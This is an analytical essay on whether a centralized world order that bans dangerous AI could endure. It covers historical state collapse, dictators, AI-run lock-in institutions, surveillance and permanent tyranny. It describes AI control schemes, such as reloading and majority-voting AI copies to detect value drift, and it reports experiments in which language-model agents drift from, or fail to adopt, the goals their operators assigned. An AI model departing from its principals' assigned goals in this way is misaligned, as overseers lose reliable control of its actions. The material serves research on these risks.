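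In the MOROS data, a state's end can be the full collapse of its political and economic institutions, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a change of ruling family after a coup. If a general overthrew the head of a securing actor but kept its inspectors at work, the dataset would record an end even though the ban on dangerous AI had survived. That would be capture, which may be much worse than decay or hardly noticeable, depending on the general. The dataset would count a state as surviving if it kept its rulers and constitution but stopped enforcing its laws.

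The choice of cases may also matter. Kemp left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear whether they were states. Among them were the Papal States and the Venetian Empire. Papal rule over central Italy and the Venetian republic each lasted about eleven centuries. Leaving out long-lived cases would make states look more fragile than they were, although including all 30 could not raise the figure from 200 years to several thousand.

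The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only when it loses its sovereignty and political independence for more than 25 years. This definition excludes the palace coups but makes the comparison with a singleton harder, because a world government has no outside power to lose its independence to and could end in this sense only by breaking up.

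Neighbours also distort the record, because a stronger state may conquer an old one when it grows weak, and historians record that as its end. Suppose conquest accounted for 60% of endings and struck healthy and weak states alike. Removing it would cut the yearly risk of ending from 0.5% to 0.2% and raise the average lifespan from 200 years to 500. But if conquerors mostly took states that were about to fall anyway, removing conquest would change little. Correcting for conquest requires knowing how each state ended, which CSER planned to code as collapse, transformation, conquest or a change of dynasty.

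Tim Kohler, another of Scheffer's co-authors, leans towards the second possibility. He regards droughts and other outside shocks as triggers, and thinks a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down. The suggested internal causes are environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth for a few, and a world government could suffer from all of them. It would also still face triggers such as droughts and epidemics, which can occur without rival states.

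The researchers also suggest slowing recovery as a warning sign, because systems close to a tipping point tend to recover more slowly from each disturbance. The Pueblo societies of what is now the American Southwest went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before. A securing actor could track how long its own inspectorate takes to return to full strength after a scandal or a budget cut. This is one of the few defences against decay that the study of past cases offers, but officials in a decaying institution may be the least willing to publish such figures.

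### How dictators lose power

A state can outlive many rulers, so its lifespan is weak evidence about Caplan's problem of succession, and the records of individual dictators are more relevant. Anders Sandberg, who researches humanity's long-term future, estimates that abolishing ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule, which lasts about twelve. A new dictator has many enemies and a high chance of losing power quickly. The risk drops once he has removed his competitors, stays fairly low for a time and then slowly rises, partly because he is getting old. Most dictators lose power to people around them, and relatively few die of natural causes.

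This is reassuring about the typical dictator, but an average gain of four years could include a few very long reigns. If nine dictators in ten gained nothing because a rival removed them anyway, and the tenth gained forty years, the average gain would still be four. Stalin and Mao, the rulers whose deaths matter most to Caplan's account, both died in office, and one ruler like them would be enough to expose a world government to the risk of a very long reign.

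Ageing also weakens a ruler's hold on power before it kills him, because supporters who expect him to die soon, and so to stop rewarding them, have less reason to protect him. An estimate that removed only natural deaths would therefore miss some of the coups that old age makes more likely. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medicine may have contributed modestly to this rise by lengthening lives, but there are other possible explanations. Nyrup credits democratic institutions with the regular turnover that keeps elected leaders younger.

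Insiders could still stage coups under a single world government, which weakens Caplan's fear of an ageless tyrant. But coups offer little protection against a tyrannical institution, because the men who remove a dictator usually want his job and take over his police.

### What changes when there is no one outside

A world government could not lose a war to another state, which is how Nazi Germany ended. Nor could its elite compare their country unfavourably with a richer one, which on Caplan's account helped to undo the Soviet Union. It would still face coups, civil war, weak successors, inequality and tangled institutions. Some of these might get worse, because fear of a neighbour gives a government a reason to stay competent. History contains hardly any governments without rivals, so there is no good way to tell from it whether one would last longer overall.

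The historical record is more informative about what would happen after the government had begun to decay. Rivals have both brought governments down and replaced them with something that worked better, so a world without rivals would lose a cause of collapse and a remedy for decay. Critics who cite the short lives of past empires as proof that centralized control would be temporary are relying partly on conquests that could no longer happen. But defenders who count the absence of conquerors as an advantage still have to explain how a failing securing actor would recover without them. By the 1980s, Soviet officials could see how badly their system was doing by comparing it with West Germany and Japan. Officials of a failing world government could compare it only with its own past, using archives they controlled.

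## An AI-run institution designed to last millions of years

Every government so far has depended on people, who grow old, change their minds and sometimes plot against their rulers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AI could replace those people and allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. If they are right, the fall of past empires doesn't show that a centralized end to AI risk wouldn't last.

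Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument doesn't require superintelligence. They also don't claim that such an institution would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, since developers might need longer to make AI systems stable enough to run it.

### Removing the usual causes of collapse

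Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the full version of the argument, goes through the main things that have destabilized governments. Any world government would remove two of these, foreign invasion and the example of richer neighbours. AI systems need not age or die, so the institution would also avoid Caplan's problem of succession. Coups often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and loyal AI systems in every essential post would do neither.

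New technology is a subtler cause of change, because it can favour groups with different values. Agriculture, for example, probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. But Finnveden and his co-authors argue that values affect who wins mainly when the competitors start out roughly equal. A previously powerless faction would find it very hard to overtake a dominant coalition with as many loyal AI workers as it wanted.

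In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how such an institution might work. A dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AGI to understand and enforce it, and makes every military and police robot obey the AGI. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places. As the enforcing systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

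Madison and Hamilton are a poor choice, because by 1791 they disagreed about whether the constitution allowed a national bank. Perfect copies of the founders would preserve their disagreements too. Forethought's full version suggests that a central interpreter could make a judgement call for everyone to follow, which would keep the institution united but give the interpreter a great deal of power.

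MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a regime would never need an heir, but if Stalin wanted to be in charge himself, each copy might want to be the one in charge. A goal such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, an example Finnveden et al. give, is easier to share. Enforcing such a ban is close to what a securing actor would have to do.

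### Storing a goal for a billion years

An institution cannot keep to its goal if it loses the record of that goal. Written laws always leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI-run institution could instead store and consult whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AGI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

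Computers occasionally corrupt the data they store. Finnveden estimated how much redundancy would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years, assuming that each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day. A bit stored once would have a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years without a flip. If the computer stores every bit five times and resets each group of five to its majority value once a day, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving unchanged.

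Earthquakes and careless technicians can destroy a whole computer, so Finnveden adds copies at five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day, and the institution replaces lost copies within a day, the chance that at least one copy always survives is about 99.96%. In total, the institution needs 25 times the original storage. A reader wondered whether needing this much storage would weaken the institution against competitors. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would need this level of protection.

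These figures depend on the five sites failing independently. If a war or cyberattack that destroyed all five at once happened on average every ten million years, the chance of lasting a million years would still be 90%, but the chance of lasting a billion would be effectively zero. Finnveden and colleagues recognize that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe out every copy. Storage is therefore a fairly small problem, provided that nobody can attack the whole system.

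### Fresh copies and majority votes

Preserving the institution's goal perfectly is not enough, because the AI systems carrying it out have to learn about a changing world. If an AI's goals were stored separately from its knowledge, it could learn new facts without changing its goals. But people seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which experience can change. If AGI works in a similar way, learning could cause value drift, a gradual change in what a system is trying to achieve.

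The proposed defence is to limit the power of any system that has been learning for a long time. Systems doing routine work would return frequently to an earlier, well-tested state. Less experienced supervisors would check the work and test the loyalty of systems that needed long experience. For an important and unfamiliar decision, the institution would start fresh copies of the original AI, brief them in different ways, and have them discuss the question and decide by majority vote.

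Majority voting among copies of an AI works extremely well against independent mistakes. If each copy gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority of three copies is wrong with a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, because at least two must be wrong. With eleven copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Software is easy to copy, and with 101 copies the chance is less than one in a billion billion.

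Adding copies doesn't prevent mistakes they all share. If a flaw in the original design misleads every copy 1% of the time, no number of copies can reduce the error rate below about 1%. At that rate, an institution that voted on 100 separate questions would have a 63% chance of making at least one shared mistake. Most of these mistakes might be harmless or easy to correct later. The worst would be mistakes about the voting procedure itself, such as which new AI design should supply future voters, because they could affect every later vote.

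Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting would eliminate drift that is effectively random. They hope to catch some shared mistakes by giving the copies different backgrounds and presenting arguments in different orders. If the order changes the answer, something has probably gone wrong. Less-informed copies could also question the better-informed ones and object to any conclusion that clearly broke the original rules. This check is hard to design because a summary that omits crucial facts can easily make a good decision sound terrible.

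In a comment on the summary, Wei Dai gave an example that these checks might miss. A civilization has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a way to produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument seems convincing because of a reasoning flaw that is widespread in the civilization, but the new method produces something other than pleasure. If every copy had the flaw, they might all vote for the change. A securing actor could make the same kind of mistake if its systems accepted a bad argument that some new type of AI fell outside its ban.

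Finnveden broadly agreed that this would remain an open problem for any civilization that kept thinking about difficult philosophical questions. He expected competent and open-minded civilizations to get most things right eventually, because they would have plenty of time and could repeat their reasoning under many conditions. An institution that feared drift more than error could instead be "unreasonably conservative". It would give most of its AI systems narrow jobs, allow a few to work on technology, and forbid anything resembling philosophy. Finnveden said this seemed like a bad idea.

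Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to block every dangerous line of reasoning. He also pointed out that deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions, so an institution could not easily stop philosophy while continuing engineering. He thought the amount of value lock-in would destroy mattered more than whether it was feasible, because feasibility would be of little interest if the only workable method destroyed 99% of the future's potential value.

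He is right about the downside, but his objection is less serious for an institution with a narrow task. Preventing AI catastrophes requires fewer philosophical judgements than maximizing pleasure. It still requires some, such as whether an emulated human brain, or a million weak systems working together, counts as dangerous AI. Freezing all technology would keep such questions to a minimum, but the world would stagnate permanently.

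### How well current AI agents keep their goals

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, keep to an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and emails from colleagues that favored the other goal, though none directly ordered it to change.

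The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. Telling a model to ignore everything except its assigned goal reduced drift significantly. With that instruction, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. But all four models drifted to some extent, and they became more likely to repeat patterns from their own records as those records grew.

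Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran several newer models through 30 rounds of the same simulation and found almost no drift. They then had these models continue from the record of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted. Several adopted its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In a longer version with a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully. Most of the others recognized the new goal and bought the right shares, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

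These results partly support the plan to use fresh copies, because the same models did well when they started without a corrupted record. But a copy started centuries after the founding would need a briefing on what had happened since. If the briefings all drew on records made by systems that had drifted, they could mislead every voter at once, even if the original AI had no flaw.

Both kinds of error from the voting example also appeared in the experiments. Most models behaved quite differently from run to run after inheriting a bad record, and a majority vote might remove some of that variation. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in a model's instructions halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, so a vote among copies of either model would not have corrected the mistake. A version of Claude Sonnet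 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new goal.

This is thin evidence about an institution meant to last millions of years. The simulations lasted a few dozen rounds, and the drift came from what the models had read during a session, whereas a long-lived system might also change through retraining. Results differed considerably between share trading and a hospital emergency room. The improvement between the two studies suggests that developers can reduce drift a great deal, but it is little evidence about the rare shared errors that would matter most over such long periods.

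### Staying dominant

An institution whose AI systems never drifted could still lose power to someone else. Forethought's full version of the argument assumes that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, and addresses only whether the institution could keep that dominance. It therefore doesn't estimate the risk involved in becoming dominant. Even with an atomic monopoly in 1946, the American government could not get Stalin to accept international control of atomic energy.

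Once dominant, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, computing power at least roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. Another decade of such progress would cut the annual cost to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion, and AGI might also make the world far richer. Total surveillance could therefore become affordable, though perhaps not in the first years, when a new institution would be most insecure.

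Finnveden and his co-authors think that much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle in space beyond its control. They also note that an institution able to prevent a revolution could still let people change the system by voting. If a new technology made most voters want to replace the institution, though, it would have to give up power, stop obeying the voters, or interfere with what they believed.

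Their main uncertainty about dominance is cybersecurity. A single hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralized system, while a more varied system might contain it. Much more capable AI is another problem, because watchers may not understand what it is doing. The institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI or ban anything better than its own systems. Staying at the forefront means repeatedly handing power to new designs, each of which could introduce a flaw. Relying on old designs avoids that risk but requires a ban on better AI that never fails.

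Natural disasters are a smaller worry. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 this century, and if that rate stayed constant, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. AI systems should do better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes cause global disasters mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

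### What the authors are and are not confident about

Forethought's full version calls two parts of the argument "solid": that an institution could preserve detailed information about its goals, and that a dominant institution could prevent disruption from outside. The authors are somewhat less certain that AGI could be aligned with those goals in the first place and kept aligned as it learns. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to.

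They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel and might bring unpredictable physical events or encounters with aliens, the threat they consider most likely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They describe the arguments as fairly robust support for the weaker conclusion that there is at least a 20% chance such stability is possible.

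These claims are all about whether such an institution is feasible. The paper doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build one, and it discusses only briefly whether people would want one. A critic can accept the whole argument and still think most attempts would decay, but one who says that every central order must decay within a few centuries has to explain which step of the argument fails.

Alignment is the least certain step and the most dangerous one to get wrong, because an institution run by misaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe from the start. The authors think people could probably solve alignment given enough time and effort, but don't predict that they will. If developers keep building more capable systems without solving it, the likely result is rule by AI systems with the wrong goals, not a return to ordinary politics.

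Timing makes this worse because a securing actor is most useful before anyone has built dangerous AI, which may be long before anyone knows how to make an AI-run institution reliable. The actor would probably have to start with ordinary officials and imperfect AI systems and improve them while in power.

### Ten secure years, then twenty

MacAskill thinks a fairly short period of control might be enough to begin with. If the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years, they could use those years to secure the next 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and his co-authors had similarly argued that an institution could start with modest stability and increase it as technology improved and it gained experience.

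Whether such an order lasts indefinitely depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first stage and halves at each later one, the probability of never failing is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. If the chance of failure stays at 10% per stage, the order has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and no chance of surviving forever.

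Even the second case is far more stable than any past government. Each stage is twice as long as the one before, so a constant 10% risk per stage means that the yearly risk halves each time. About 53% of these orders would last 630 years, within the range that Convergence Analysis asks for, and 17% would last more than 1.3 million years. All of them would eventually decay, but possibly too late to matter.

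MacAskill also thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely to arise in the decades after AGI, and that rulers who had secured their position for a while would usually want to secure it for longer. History offers plenty of evidence that rulers want this, but much less that each success in extending their rule makes the next one easier. States in the study by Scheffer and colleagues became more likely to end over their first two centuries. AI might reverse that pattern by removing ageing and disloyal officials, but only if the earlier premises hold. The process could entrench a terrible regime as easily as a good one.

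Distributed management would have the same 81% chance of never failing if its members used each safe period to halve the risk in the next one. A single actor may make and enforce long-term plans more easily, but its people have more opportunity to neglect the danger they were supposed to prevent and spend the safe years protecting themselves from removal.

The early stages matter most for any order meant to escape in this way. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, more than half of failures happen in the first ten years. During those years, the securing actor would still rely on human officials who could betray it and on AI systems it had barely had time to test.

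## A world order that lasts but has the wrong values

An AI-run institution that never drifted from its goals would also preserve its founders' mistakes. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a dominant power whose AI enforces a constitution indefinitely. If the American framers had owned such an AI in 1787, it would have enforced a constitution that protected slavery. Abolishing slavery required an amendment ratified by three quarters of the states. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, so at least seven of those 15 would have had to agree. The country abolished slavery only after a civil war, which an AI in command of every soldier could have prevented.

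MacAskill writes that the liberal values of the US Constitution's framers might last for an extremely long time if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values. If the framers had been able to build such institutions themselves, they would have preserved their mistakes too.

### How a mistake could become permanent

Old age has removed many bad rulers and some bad ideas, but MacAskill expects that technology developed after AGI could stop people ageing or copy their minds into computers. Whoever held power at the time might then never have to give it up. A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would also have a selfish reason to entrench himself, because he would enjoy the benefits himself. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses as older scientists die, and MacAskill thinks the same may be true of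 moral progress. But people also change their minds during their lives. American support for same-sex marriage rose within every generation, including the oldest. An ageless society could therefore correct some of its errors if its rulers allowed it to.

Rulers might also choose what the next generation wanted. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AI systems, whose makers can decide their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to do the same for children. The subjects of a future dictatorship would then probably support it sincerely, and it would not need to watch them. If 99% of them approved the constitution in a referendum, their approval would not be evidence that it was good. A free society could make a similar mistake by giving all its children the moral views of the day. Caplan, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, raises his estimate of the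 chance of a thousand-year world tyranny from 5% to 10% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and governments regulate it extensively. If parents remain free to choose, he lowers it to 3%.

People may also become able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, and a party loyalist could make his loyalty irrevocable to prove it to his comrades. Complete certainty is far more dangerous than near-certainty. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, someone 99.9999% sure of a doctrine would become 99% sure it was false after eight independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if it was false. Someone with no doubt at all would never change his mind, because the formula multiplies his doubt by the strength of the evidence, so zero doubt stays at zero.

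In a single world order, dissenters would have nowhere to go. When Mary I of England burned Protestants in the 1550s, about 800 others fled to cities such as Geneva and Frankfurt, and many returned after her death to help shape the English church. The Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect in southern France, had few safe refuges. Pope Innocent III's crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill cites both persecutions as evidence that rulers try to entrench their beliefs.

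### Whether dictators tend to be cruel

The worst permanent order might be one whose ruler enjoyed other people's suffering. Such a ruler might torture his enemies for entertainment. MacAskill claims that the people likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to have the traits psychologists call the dark tetrad: sadism, narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

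In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill gives two sources for this claim. One is Scientific American's *The Psychology of Dictatorship*, a blog post about the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il. The other, *Psychopathology of Dictators* (2020), cites that post, so the two are not independent.

The blog post draws on work by the psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal, who had others rate dictators on a personality questionnaire. Five academics rated Hitler, eleven former Iraqi nationals rated Saddam Hussein, and one South Korean psychiatrist rated Kim. All three scored between about 76 and 81 for sadism, where 50 is average. But they were among the most notorious dictators of the last century, so they are a poor guide to dictators in general.

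Other research adds little about sadism. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates of dark personality traits* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of politicians. Four fifths relied at least partly on people judging politicians from a distance, and half concerned only the United States. Only five covered sadism, and their subjects were Hitler, Saddam, Kim, Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

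The evidence for the other three traits is better. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used more than 1,800 scholars' ratings of 157 candidates in elections around the world. They compared 14 successful politicians whom observers often call autocrats, including Putin, Erdoğan and Trump, with the other 143. On a scale from 0 to 4, the autocrats averaged 3.05 for psychopathy and the others 2.15. The autocrats also scored higher for narcissism and Machiavellianism. The gap in psychopathy shrank to half a point when Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates. However, the raters knew these politicians' reputations and on average leaned slightly to the left. The study also left out countries without competitive elections, so it provides little evidence about rulers who took power by force.

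MacAskill's claim is plausible, because anyone who fights for absolute power presumably wants it badly, but the evidence for it is thin. Even if he is right, most dictators may not be sadists. If 1% of people were strongly sadistic and were ten times as likely as anyone else to become dictators, about 9% of dictators would be sadists. A 9% chance of a sadist would still be a terrible risk if the office were permanent. The risk also depends on how the ruler gains power, since a treaty conference might choose a very different person from the one who would win a coup. Elections don't reliably filter out dangerous candidates. In one study that Smith and colleagues describe, a one-point higher psychopathy rating was associated with a 6% larger share of the vote.

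### Good intentions and badly chosen goals

A kind founder could also do permanent harm. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that advanced AI systems will deserve moral consideration and that a state will refuse to protect them. Suppose a founder believes that software cannot suffer and writes a constitution that treats all software as property. If he is wrong, and software that can suffer later does most of the world's work, conscientious officials could oversee a moral catastrophe for millions of years without noticing it.

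MacAskill argues that people today have almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. Yet he sees why well-meaning people who are confident in their values might do it. Leaving those values open to change can look reckless to them, because a fascist regime might come to power later. Imposing a single founder's vision would also give up the benefits of compromise. For example, people who cared most about wilderness and people who cared most about having many descendants could each get much of what they wanted by settling different planets.

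In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson describes a world government that could go wrong even if nobody in it was cruel or bigoted. It is a futarchy, in which voters choose the goal and betting markets choose the policies, and its goal is to preserve itself and please its residents. It would have no reason to intervene if changing customs led people to have fewer and fewer children, as long as the people who were alive stayed happy. If each generation lasted 30 years and was 30% smaller than the one before, the population would fall from eight billion to eight million in about 580 years, and surveys could show high public satisfaction the whole time.

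Hanson had earlier worried that a world government might rot or destroy itself, and he now calls a competent one with bad values the most worrisome scenario. He thinks a large futarchy with a long-term goal incompatible with decline might be what humanity needs to reach the stars, so the choice of goal matters greatly. No country has governed itself by futarchy, so its competence is unproven. But any effective authority that pursues a narrow measure could competently serve bad values. If a securing actor judged itself only by the number of AI catastrophes, it could succeed fully by that measure by banning most computers and imprisoning people who complained.

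A well-meaning founder might listen to a good argument, but stopping a sadist would probably require removing them from power. The residents of a futarchy with a faulty goal could vote for a better one. But if the goal was the government's self-preservation, and traders expected such a vote to shorten its life, the markets would favour policies that prevented the vote.

### Fixing only the procedure for change

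The main reply is that a centralized order should make very little permanent. Its founders could fix a procedure for changing the rules, along with a few prohibitions such as a ban on dangerous AI, and leave everything else open. Toby Ord proposes that once humanity is safe, it should undertake a long reflection, a period for working out what the best future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill treats this as one version of what he calls viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself to a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. This is compatible with a technical point from Finnveden and his co-authors that an institution could be stable against every source of change except those it endorses, such as votes.

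Germany's constitution already works a little like this. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament can change most of it, but no majority may abolish its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles. Unamendable rules can also protect something evil. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently denied Congress the power to interfere with slavery in the states. Too few states ratified the amendment before the Civil War made it irrelevant.

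In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests avoiding permanent rules at the start. The country leading in AI could pause development for a month and extend the pause if people needed longer to think. It could also invite representatives of every country to a one-month constitutional convention. If they could not settle everything, they could adopt a constitution that expired after a year and then negotiate another. A one-month arrangement is far easier to agree on than one lasting a century, and later decisions would benefit from better information and better AI advice.

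A commenter on the post, Jacob Watts, objected that a series of ever-longer constitutions might itself gradually lead to lock-in. That could happen if the ban on dangerous AI expired along with the constitution, because almost everyone would then have a reason to renew it, even those who thought it unjust. Britain brought back its income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. But Parliament also changes the tax almost every year, so regular renewal can keep a rule open to revision even when nobody expects it to lapse.

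### Who decides which changes are legitimate

Somebody has to apply a procedure for change. In March 1933 the German parliament voted, by the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional change, to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The government had arrested many Communist deputies and kept the rest away, and storm troopers surrounded the building. An AI enforcing the constitution of the time would have had to decide whether this was a legitimate amendment or a coup, and it could not have decided just by counting the votes.

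Changes in values are harder to assess, because the judge has to distinguish good arguments from manipulation. A judge trained by founders who thought software could not suffer might dismiss an AI system's complaints as a malfunction, and reject a correct argument for AI rights as based on faulty evidence. The founders could tell the judge to defer to public opinion instead. That would help only if the public had formed its opinions freely, which the judge would again have to decide.

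Even a perfect procedure is useless if the people in charge never use it. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might give up power or reflect deeply on his values, but thinks extensive reflection would become less likely. Moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views against critics, which a dictator can avoid doing. MacAskill also notes that defining lock-in as a state nobody can escape leaves out some of the most important cases, in which the people in power could change course but never do.

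Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the ruler allows a serious review of the constitution. If that chance stays constant, the chance of a review within a thousand years is 63%. If it instead falls smoothly, halving every century as officials grow used to the rules, the chance that a review ever happens is only 13%. As with survival under a falling hazard rate, the chance that no review ever happens is e^(−H), where H is the yearly chance added up over all time. In the second case, H is about 0.14.

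### Safeguards that also block reform

Loyal police, stored copies of the founders' minds and a ban on rival institutions would make an order less likely to decay, but they would also obstruct anyone trying to correct its values. Reformers would need a way to replace officials, change the rules or train the enforcing AI differently, and a faction could use the same methods to capture the order.

Whether to leave a constitution open to revision depends on how likely its founders were to be wrong. Suppose a review has a 60% chance of correcting a bad constitution and a 20% chance of letting a faction ruin a good one. The review then improves the odds only if the chance that the constitution is bad exceeds 25%. If that chance starts at 50%, one review cuts it to 30% and a second to 26%. Further reviews bring it closer to 25% but never below, because by then they ruin good constitutions almost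 as often as they repair bad ones. This calculation optimistically assumes that a faction that captured the order would allow the next review.

Founders could improve these odds by requiring a long delay between proposing a change and adopting it, or separate approval from many regions. Either rule would hinder a sudden seizure of power more than a patient campaign for reform. But these rules would do little against a patient faction, and they would prolong an injustice while reformers waited.

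### What a count of extinctions leaves out

Permanent tyranny would count as a success if humanity's survival were the only measure. A securing actor might give humanity an 82% chance of surviving a thousand years, compared with 14% under distributed management, and still be a bad choice if most of the surviving worlds were horrible. The definition of existential catastrophe includes such outcomes as well as extinction, but estimates of extinction risk alone leave them out.

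MacAskill shows how large the omission could be. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, but the future that follows would be only 10% as good as the best possible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. The figures are illustrative, though he says they are close to his own views. He also acknowledges that how to improve the long-term future is less clear than how to prevent a catastrophe, and calls this the strongest argument against his approach.

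Estimates of the risk of lasting tyranny depend heavily on whether somebody has already united the world. 80,000 Hours puts the risk over the next century at about 0.3%. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. The last figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. A completed centralized exit would already have overcome much of that resistance. If the chance of success were 50%, the risk would be about 3%. Caplan's estimate for a thousand-year world tyranny is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

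People also disagree about how bad such a tyranny would be. 80,000 Hours calls it "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction", because billions of people could be trapped in a terrible situation with very little hope of recovery. The Khmer Rouge, which ruled Cambodia for only four years, murdered about a quarter of its population. People who give great weight to suffering have the strongest reason to agree with 80,000 Hours. MacAskill thinks bad things such as suffering deserve perhaps four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. But a tyranny might contain little suffering if its subjects were designed to be content. People who care mainly about happiness would probably prefer that to an empty world, though people who care more about freedom might not.

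Many people would also prefer tyranny to extinction because a tyranny might end. MacAskill weakens this argument by arguing that extinction might not leave the universe empty. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if no such species evolved, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. A permanent tyranny could prevent both. These guesses are highly speculative, but they show that extinction is not clearly more final than tyranny.

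The disagreement could decide whether a centralized exit is worth attempting. Let a good future be worth 100 and extinction 0. Suppose distributed management has a 20% chance of ending in extinction and otherwise leads to a good future, so it is worth 80. Suppose a securing actor would cut the chance of extinction to 5% but bring a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the centralized exit is worth 85, which is better than distributed management. If tyranny is worth −100, the centralized exit is worth only 75. The two options are equal when tyranny is worth −50.

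## A single national AI project captured by a few people

The risk of permanent tyranny depends partly on who controls the securing actor. A project that begins with good aims and public support could end up serving a handful of people. The most developed analysis of this danger concerns a proposal to merge all advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries into one project. Such a project is one of the more plausible ways for a state to get far enough ahead to attempt a centralized exit, though it would not be one by itself, because China would still have its own AI developers.

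Nationalizing AI companies is now debated in ordinary politics. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and says that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. Nationalizing the companies would not necessarily merge them, since a government could own several competing laboratories.

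### One project compared with several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh merging Western AGI projects into one in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define a single project as one where only one organization does pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Several companies that each needed a licence for large training runs would still count as several projects.

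A merger would stop Western companies racing one another, but the benefit might be modest because regulation could also slow that race and teams inside a single project might still compete. Competition also has benefits, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

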